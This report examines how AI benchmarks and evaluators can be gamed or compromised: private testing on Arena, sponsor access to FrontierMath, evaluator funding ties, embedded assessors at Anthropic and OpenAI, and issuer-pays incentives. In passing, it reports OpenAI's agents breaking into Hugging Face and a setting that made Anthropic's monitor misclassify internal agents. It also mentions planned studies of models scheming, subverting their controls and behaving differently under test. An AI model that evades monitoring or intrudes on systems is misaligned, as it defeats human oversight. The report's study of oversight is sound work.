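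Epoch AI now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and access to data, and the benchmark's page states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI alone owns its newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and that it consists of problems no mathematician has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. A program called a verifier checks proposed solutions, and Epoch AI retires a problem once someone solves it. Any organisation can buy access to the verifiers, but only OpenAI had done so at the launch in July 2026. Access lets a buyer check attempts in private, and although the terms are equal, only organisations that can afford them get that opportunity.

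### The chatbot ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated *d* points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time. New questions arrive every day, which should make the ranking harder to train for than a fixed list of problems.

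*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to identify models that companies were testing anonymously. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking. They disclosed this and said they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to come up less often than its rivals.

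The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. They found 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted as experiments. A company could test a variant, see its rating and never publish that rating.

A few companies also received much of the data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. Private variants brought in extra data, but the site also showed some companies' models far more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while a model from Reka never took part in more than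 3.3 per cent. The site had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Companies that ran models on their own servers could record every question those models received, while developers whose models ran elsewhere could request only 20 per cent of the data.

To measure how much this data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They compared each version with one of Meta's models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site. The version trained without site data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, while the version trained on 70 per cent site data won 49.9 per cent. That version scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9 per cent compared with 66.5, so the site data had mainly prepared it for this kind of contest.

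LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that another AI model, rather than human voters, had judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the gain might not carry over to the ranking. This is a fair caution about the size of the effect, but it does not show that the data was useless. LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the ranking's activity, compared with the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the paper. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the paper's share was 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models alone and 38.6 per cent with open-weight models included.

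LMArena replied that its private testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said larger companies submitted more because they built more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had inferred from the lack of academic submissions that only some developers knew about the option. The counts fit either explanation. They show that developers used private testing very unequally, but they do not show that LMArena refused anyone who asked.

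In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 model in the public ranking was a customised version, optimised for human preference. Anyone who chose Llama 4 from the ranking could have ended up with a different model from the one that earned the rating.

LMArena has changed its rules several times since. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, it promised to list retired models publicly and release all the votes behind the ranking (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the new model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a stricter rule from 18 September 2025, under which any model that a developer tested anonymously before release is marked "preliminary" until it has enough new votes.

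Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps that mark and requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it will not stop the test or hide the result. A developer may still test several unreleased variants, receive the ratings privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a fixed limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither.

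### How much private testing can add

Suppose a developer submits *N* equally good variants. Each measured rating equals the true rating plus random error from the particular sample of users and questions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error *s*, the best of the *N* ratings will on average exceed the true rating by *s* times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. That expected maximum is 0 for one variant, 1.16 for five and 2.00 for 27.

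Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. The published margins were about ±21 points. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error was about 11 points. That is roughly what one would expect from 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current rules. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

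| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 11 points | Gain if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |

A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of contests instead of 50, a difference few users would notice. It can still change a ranking, since the two identical copies were only 17 points apart and four other models ranked between them. That gap is within normal error, as LMArena said, but a company that can publish the higher rating and discard the lower one benefits from the error.

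The paper's own simulation produced larger gains, although the figures in its summary and main text differ. One gives about 100 points from 10 variants, and the other gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation mixed random error with real differences between variants, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. The second objection is good if the best variant on the site is also the best for other purposes and the company releases it. Meta did not meet the second of these conditions, because it did not release its customised Llama 4 model.

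Votes collected after the winner is chosen reduce the gain. If 27 variants each receive 1,000 private votes and the winner then gets 2,000 public ones, pooling all 3,000 cuts the gain from 22 points to about 7. Counting only the public votes would reduce the expected gain to zero.

Private testing could do more damage when a rule depends on a pass mark. In the invented network-attack test, with its 20 per cent limit and 25 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 32 per cent would pass by luck about 14 per cent of the time. If its developer ran five independent tests and submitted only the most favourable result, the model would pass about 53 per cent of the time, rising to about 98 per cent with 27 tests.

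### Safeguards and their costs

Hidden test questions work best if the developer never receives them, but an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. The ARC Prize Foundation deals with this by keeping two hidden sets. It uses one for commercial models it tests over the internet and reserves the other for contest entries that run offline. Most leading developers will not hand over a model to run offline, so their models' scores come from the less protected set.

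Another option is to replace the questions regularly. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research-level mathematics, released a second batch of ten problems in 2026. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven. New problems are hard to leak in advance, but experts have to write and mark each batch. With only ten problems, each answer is worth 10 percentage points, and a higher score on the next batch could simply be due to easier problems.

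An equal limit on submissions would help smaller developers most. Reducing the number of equally good variants from 27 to three lowers the expected gain from 2.00 standard errors to 0.85, or from 22 points to 9 at the higher noise level. The limit has to apply to the total tested before a release, because a company allowed three at a time could still test 27 in nine rounds. Companies would lose some useful feedback, and a determined one might submit extra variants through a partner.

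Publishing every run would let readers correct for selection. Companies would object that this reveals unreleased products, but the benchmark's owner could publish the scores under code names and identify the developer when the model comes out. Adamczewski and Bloom take a related approach in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They fixed a list of 68 unsolved problems in advance, gave each of five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem, and reported all the results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none. They were responding partly to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in the field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A full run can cost up to $20,400 per system, and the commitment to report all results covers only the benchmark's own tests, so a developer can still try the same problems in private.

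Sponsors could also pay for a benchmark without seeing the questions. Foundations can do this easily because they have no model to promote, and Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. However, Epoch AI approached several potential funders in 2024 before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, so funding that doesn't require access to the questions may be hard to find. A pooled fund could collect money from several developers, as long as none of them received the questions.

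A consortium such as MLCommons spreads cost and control among its members, who develop benchmarks in shared working groups, so no single sponsor owns the result. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to hazardous requests. The official test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts, and developers can practise on a separate set. For MLPerf, an older MLCommons benchmark of computing speed, companies run published tests on their own machines. Before the results are released jointly, the companies inspect one another's entries, and as rivals they have the knowledge and motive to catch false claims.

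Developers have less reason to object to a test when it is easy for all of them. Most AILuminate grades compare a chatbot with a reference based on existing open models, so a good grade means that the chatbot is at least about as safe as those models. It does not establish that the remaining danger is acceptable. A consortium in which developers hold many seats needs outside members who can argue for a stricter scale. It would also benefit from the voting limits that standards committees use.

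A public institute could keep the questions instead. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider government institutes well suited to tests that need classified information, strong security or independence from developers. The drawbacks are the expense and the risk of discouraging other organisations from building evaluations. They suggest institutes could share the work with outside contractors, which brings in specialists but takes effort to coordinate. The institute would also need conflict-of-interest rules for its staff.

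For years, NIST has tested developers' face recognition software on images they cannot see. It publishes the results with the developers' names and limits how often each one can submit a new version. The method works because NIST can run the software on its own computers and companies are willing to hand it over. For the largest AI models, an institute would need either the model itself or a way to test it on the developer's servers without the developer recording the questions.

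### Current rules at three owners

| | Arena | Epoch AI, FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Epoch AI, Open Problems | MLCommons, MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors and customers | OpenAI commissioned the problems | Buyers of the verifiers, after a foundation-funded pilot | Member organisations |
| Who sees the tasks beforehand | Nobody has a full list, because users write them | OpenAI has most problems and solutions | Everyone, but no solutions exist | Everyone |
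| Private testing | Several variants, with no fixed limit | OpenAI can test on the problems it holds | Verifier buyers can check their own attempts | Companies run the tests themselves |
| Publication | Compulsory for public models once testing starts; optional for unreleased variants | Epoch AI may publish any model's result | Epoch AI lists accepted solutions | Joint release, with withdrawal possible beforehand |

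LMArena became a company in 2025 and raised money from investors. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for 2026 explains scoring changes to "the community and our customers". If those customers include developers in the ranking, Arena has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive to them. Arena could still allow private tests but remove the rating advantage developers get from testing several versions and releasing the best scorer, by calculating each public rating only from votes cast after release. Reliable ratings for new models would then take longer.

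Epoch AI cannot fix the older FrontierMath problems as easily, because OpenAI owns them. A second group of mathematicians would need OpenAI's written permission even to check the answers.

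## Conditions for calling an evaluator independent

Outside evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or to find out how the company supervises the AI agents that do some of its research. Lawmakers and officials nevertheless count on evaluators to be independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to use qualified, independent external evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual independent audit of their compliance.

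An evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. It may refuse a developer's money but hire the developer's former staff. Or it may have generous donors but see only the records the developer chooses to show.

### How much outside evaluation there is

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, a report on what the model can do and how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, matched each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 per cent were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card.

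The same few outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some of them received money from developers they help to evaluate. A small set of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the funding, which was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders and recipients had been matched at random.

The low outside share fits how developers describe third-party assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents it as a complement to the work of companies' own teams, for use "where appropriate".

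A count of evaluations gives a short automated test the same weight as a month of investigation. Developers also write the system cards, so an outside evaluation that a developer chose not to cite would be missing from the sample. The researchers could map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. The true network is probably denser, since their map would miss an undisclosed contract, a job offer or a donor's private shareholding. Concentrated funding means that a handful of funders could weaken much of the field by withdrawing their support, but it does not prove bias, since few donors may be interested in the subject.

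### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have written their own definition of independence. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency.

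METR and Transluce were also among the first to adopt AEF-1. This departs from Kalkar and colleagues' principle that those who set rules should not apply them. Evaluators have reason to set a standard they already meet. But they also have reason to ask for more access and freedom to publish than developers want to give, so not all their interests favour a weak standard.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers promised to admit *embedded assessors*, evaluators whose staff work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 people have since signed. The letter and AEF-1 together cover six subjects.

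**Control.** Section 2.2 of AEF-1 sets this condition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." It applies only to the developer of the system under evaluation. The letter more broadly rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company.

The letter forbids any payment or reward that depends on the findings, but not a fixed fee. It also forbids any other significant commercial business with the developers.

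AEF-1 handles shareholdings through disclosure. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and the section's third item covers equity that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.

**Employment.** The fifth item in the same section is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

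Under the letter, embedded assessors should have access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They should also be able to speak privately with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is exempt.

**Publication.** Evaluators should keep full editorial control over their findings. A developer may redact the findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

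An evaluator either meets or fails the condition on control. It only has to disclose conflicts of interest under section 2.4, so it could have several and still comply. This is sensible in a small field, but it means that much depends on which questions the checklist contains.

### One assessment against the conditions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful test because in it METR answered questions from the checklist. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change AI caused. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is a little over half a year's work for one person.

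METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

| Subject | The Forum's condition | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
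| Control | No organisational or financial control by the developer | METR is a separate nonprofit |
| Payment | No payment that depends on the findings | No payment; free tokens (model usage), mostly for data analysis |
| Equity | Disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | METR is a nonprofit, so nobody can own shares in it |
| Employment | Disclosure of simultaneous jobs | "No", although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic |
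| Access | Equal to that of senior employees doing similar work | Internal data and interviews, but no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |
| Publication | Time-limited redaction on specified grounds | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

METR did well on control and payment. Access fell short of the condition in the letter, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the assessment's limitations. Anthropic's right to redact was also much broader than the Forum recommends. The work began in August, before the letter appeared and before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators, which may explain part of the gap.

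The "No" on employment was accurate, because discussing a job is different from having one. METR also disclosed the talks, and the critic who drew attention to them cites those disclosures. But an official who read only the "No" would not have learned about the talks. The chief tester in the invented case, who left the leading developer last year and may want to go back, could give the same answer.

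METR's conflict-of-interest policy is more demanding. Staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person who has it contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this record would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders would probably trust it less if the person negotiating with Anthropic had also drafted the conclusions, but not if that person had only checked some calculations.

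### The objections to AEF-1

The critic, researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, wrote two posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), described a pattern of ties around the Forum's members, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. The chief executive of one group he examined, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a philanthropic adviser and two research organisations with similar funders. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build his diagrams of these ties and invited corrections, so any single link deserves checking, but his argument does not depend on any one of them.

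People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, the only reply he reports. He made the standard the subject of his second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on 3 December. He complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without drawing on the large literature about conflicts of interest in other fields, while the policy of the main committee of medical journal editors is about one page long.

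Bak-Coleman's clearest objection concerns employment. The word "simultaneously" in AEF-1's question excludes a job that ended last month, past consulting and an open job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission. Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the job talks. One researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report covering OpenAI, but METR's checklist for that report did not mention the earlier job.

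AEF-1 supports him on the specific question. The general duty in section 2.4 arguably covers recent jobs, since they are potential conflicts, but people filling in a form tend to disclose only what it asks about. A 48-month look-back would now reach December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and would cover most of the technology's commercial history. Disclosing jobs from that period would take one line per person, but excluding people because of them could remove many of those who know how the companies work.

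Past and future jobs with the developer also need different treatment. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment but usually has nothing to gain from the next report, while someone negotiating a salary with the developer has something to gain. An evaluator could require anyone discussing a job with the developer to step away from the assessment until the talks end.

Bak-Coleman's second objection is that section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under assessment but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's systems. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The letter would bar ownership or governance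 by a rival, though it leaves open how large a stake counts as ownership. The American heart associations' recusal rule for medical guidelines also covers ties to makers of competing products. Rival investment raises an additional concern in AI because the assessor may see confidential plans as well as have a motive to be harsh.

Bak-Coleman illustrates his point about families with an invented man who founds an AI company with his sister and their father's money. The man gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is assessing the company, she offers him a job with a much higher salary. He gives a favourable evaluation and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific item in the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts surely would, if the man were honest. The standard therefore requires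 him to disclose his ties, but it relies on him to recognise and report them without a prompt. Adding questions about relatives and close personal relationships would be easy.

Conflicts of interest are harder to rule out when they come through an evaluator's donors. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets these donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of funding depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies. A damaging report before a listing could therefore reduce the money available for any future grant to the evaluator.

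Bak-Coleman expects people to answer that some donors have already moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and no longer profit personally, but the charity still has an interest in a high share price. However, these donors fund evaluators largely because they worry about AI, and may value a critical report more than the money it costs them. There is no public evidence that a donor changed a finding. Bak-Coleman is concerned about structure and public trust rather than individual misconduct, and asks how people would feel about an evaluator of oil companies with similar funding. Requiring evaluators to name their large donors' holdings in AI companies would let readers decide for themselves.

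An evaluator that wants future access has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if the developer says nothing. This incentive falls outside "organizational or financial control" on any ordinary reading. Disclosure cannot remove it and would tell readers little, because almost every evaluator of unreleased models is in the same position. In its letter, the Forum calls for protection against retaliation over unflattering conclusions and mentions lawsuits and funding as examples, but it does not mention a developer declining to renew an agreement.

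### The terms for embedded assessors

Embedded assessment began on a small scale. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, spending six days on site at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

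On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team also received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

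| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Access | Similar to employees' | Limited to an agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
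| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw access | Pilots lapse unless OpenAI agrees to extend them |

The developer chooses its assessor in every case. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR refused payment for the November report, which fits that definition, but its embedded team depends on Anthropic for laptops, offices and nearly all of its evidence. An assessor that also charged its host would depend on the same company for income, workspace and information.

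Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the company's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, made under a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

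The two assessors that described their tasks have fairly narrow ones. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. If all six of its staff work on this full-time, Apollo will spend about 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR spent on its November report. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI for some time on methods to stop models from scheming. That experience is useful, but Apollo could end up judging techniques it helped to study.

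Working on a developer's premises creates another kind of dependence. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, supervision and activity logs to protect trade secrets. These measures could also show the developer which records an assessor opens and what the assessor suspects. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence and results are hard to trust unless the evaluators have privacy. An agreement could keep the logs with a security team that must treat them as confidential unless it finds a breach, so that the managers under assessment do not learn what the assessor is investigating.

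### What developers can remove from a report

The publication terms for METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. They had agreed to do the review, published on 20 October 2026, before the new terms. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording and improved its methods after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but less so about vetoes in general, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows.

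The terms for the November assessment allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether a finding depended heavily on removed material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

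Readers can still check part of the argument. According to Bot Mutiny, improvement on Anthropic's own version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's view that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration is more of a judgement, and METR called it substantially uncertain. To the extent that the redacted material shaped such judgements, readers have to trust METR instead of examining the evidence, so each redaction makes the evaluator's independence more important.

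Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the whole field relies too much on this kind of trust. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an advanced AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. She would prefer that companies publish the evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. But some of this evidence would help rivals build more powerful models faster, which could increase the risk being assessed. A time limit, as the Forum proposes, is a reasonable answer to both concerns. Details of Anthropic's research methods will probably be worth much less to competitors after a year or two, but outsiders could still use them to check whether METR's estimate was sound.

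Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control and state whether redactions affected the conclusions. But they also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way for developers to limit legal and reputational risk. Such a clause would in effect give the developer a veto over publication.

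Access can lead to disputes too. On 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work. The limits may prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Without that right, people might have mistaken an inconclusive result for one that found no problems, but the right did not give Apollo the missing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers should have to give specific reasons for refusing access requests, and that serious unresolved concerns should go to the developer's board.

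### Close enough to see, far enough to judge

Embedded assessors have already found problems that outsiders would probably have missed. In the March pilot, METR discovered that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to misclassify what internal agents were doing, which made their activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

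The argument against close ties between evaluators and developers is that people find it hard to judge those they live and work among. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

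The labour pool makes these ties hard to avoid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a few government agencies. Anthropic would often like to hire the people who can find a flaw in its monitoring, or they used to work for a similar company.

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that it is not simply lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, and criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey behind it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. These reviews do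 not rule out a subtler bias, since METR could be strict about methods while sharing Anthropic's general view of which dangers matter. METR also reports that it supports AI companies in developing their safety policies, so it may have helped shape the framework it later uses to judge a company.

Some of the problems caused by close ties between evaluators and developers are avoidable. US law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work for one year with an institution they supervised, and senior audit staff from moving into senior financial jobs at a client within a year. Charnock and colleagues mention these rules mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, and suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a developer's competitors. To protect independence, the ban has to cover the developer being assessed. A ban on joining only competitors could weaken independence,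 because the developer an evaluator had just assessed would become the easiest place to get the next job. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which will protect assessors' judgement only if they cover jobs at OpenAI itself.

Staff who accept a one-year ban on working for the field's best-paying employers make a real sacrifice, and evaluators may have to pay more to recruit them. The ban could therefore apply only to those who write or approve the conclusions. Specialists who join for a few weeks would instead disclose their job plans and leave the final judgement to others.

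Nobody yet knows how much closeness changes an assessor's conclusions, because no second team has examined the same confidential evidence. The OpenAI pilots may allow a limited comparison, since Apollo and Transluce will both assess how well tests bring out deceptive or subversive behaviour. If they agree, their agreement will be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams, because both come from the same small field. A team from a large consultancy or a university would have different colleagues and career prospects. But it would probably need months to learn what METR's staff already know, and somebody would have to check whether the consultancy sells other services to the developer.

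## Paying for evaluation without choosing the evaluator

A consultancy that sells other services to a developer has a reason to keep it happy. An evaluator with no other business has a similar reason if the developer decides whether to hire it again. This arrangement is called *issuer-pays*, after the bond market, where a bond's issuer usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Most audits work the same way, and so will the annual audits that Illinois requires of large AI developers from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be "financially independent" of those developers, but the developers will still hire them.

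### How repeat business rewards lenience

Suppose half of all evaluators use strict tests, which 50 per cent of models pass, and half use loose tests, which 90 per cent pass. All of them report honestly. A developer keeps its evaluator after a pass and switches after a fail, and is equally likely to end up with a strict or a loose one. In each round, a quarter of the strict evaluators' clients move to loose evaluators, while one in twenty of the loose evaluators' clients move to strict ones. The split stabilises when the loose evaluators have five-sixths of the clients. By then the overall pass rate has risen from 70 to 83 per cent, although no evaluator has changed its tests and the models are no safer. A strict evaluator that notices its clients leaving for loose ones also has a reason to loosen its tests.

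Credit ratings are the best-known case. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate securities, including some backed by risky mortgages. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

The collapse alone does not prove that payment distorted the ratings, since an agency could have made an honest mistake about the housing market. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that offer more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted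 later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### What the rating reforms left in place

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased supervision of the agencies. It created an Office of Credit Ratings within the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and added reporting and disclosure duties. According to an SEC release, its staff must examine every registered agency at least once a year. The SEC (2025) reported that its examiners found one small agency had rewarded analysts for speed regardless of quality, under a system that appeared to serve sales goals. The agency dropped the system, but staff still saw apparent deficiencies in its controls.

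Congress also considered taking the choice of agency away from issuers. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to study a system in which a public utility or self-regulatory organisation would assign agencies to rate structured products, such as bundles of mortgages. It then had to introduce that system unless it found a better alternative. The study raised concerns that issuers could still buy extra ratings from agencies they preferred, that some agencies might not take part, and that the market might work much as before even if most did. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC set out three options in December 2012 and recommended a roundtable as the next step. It has not introduced the assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

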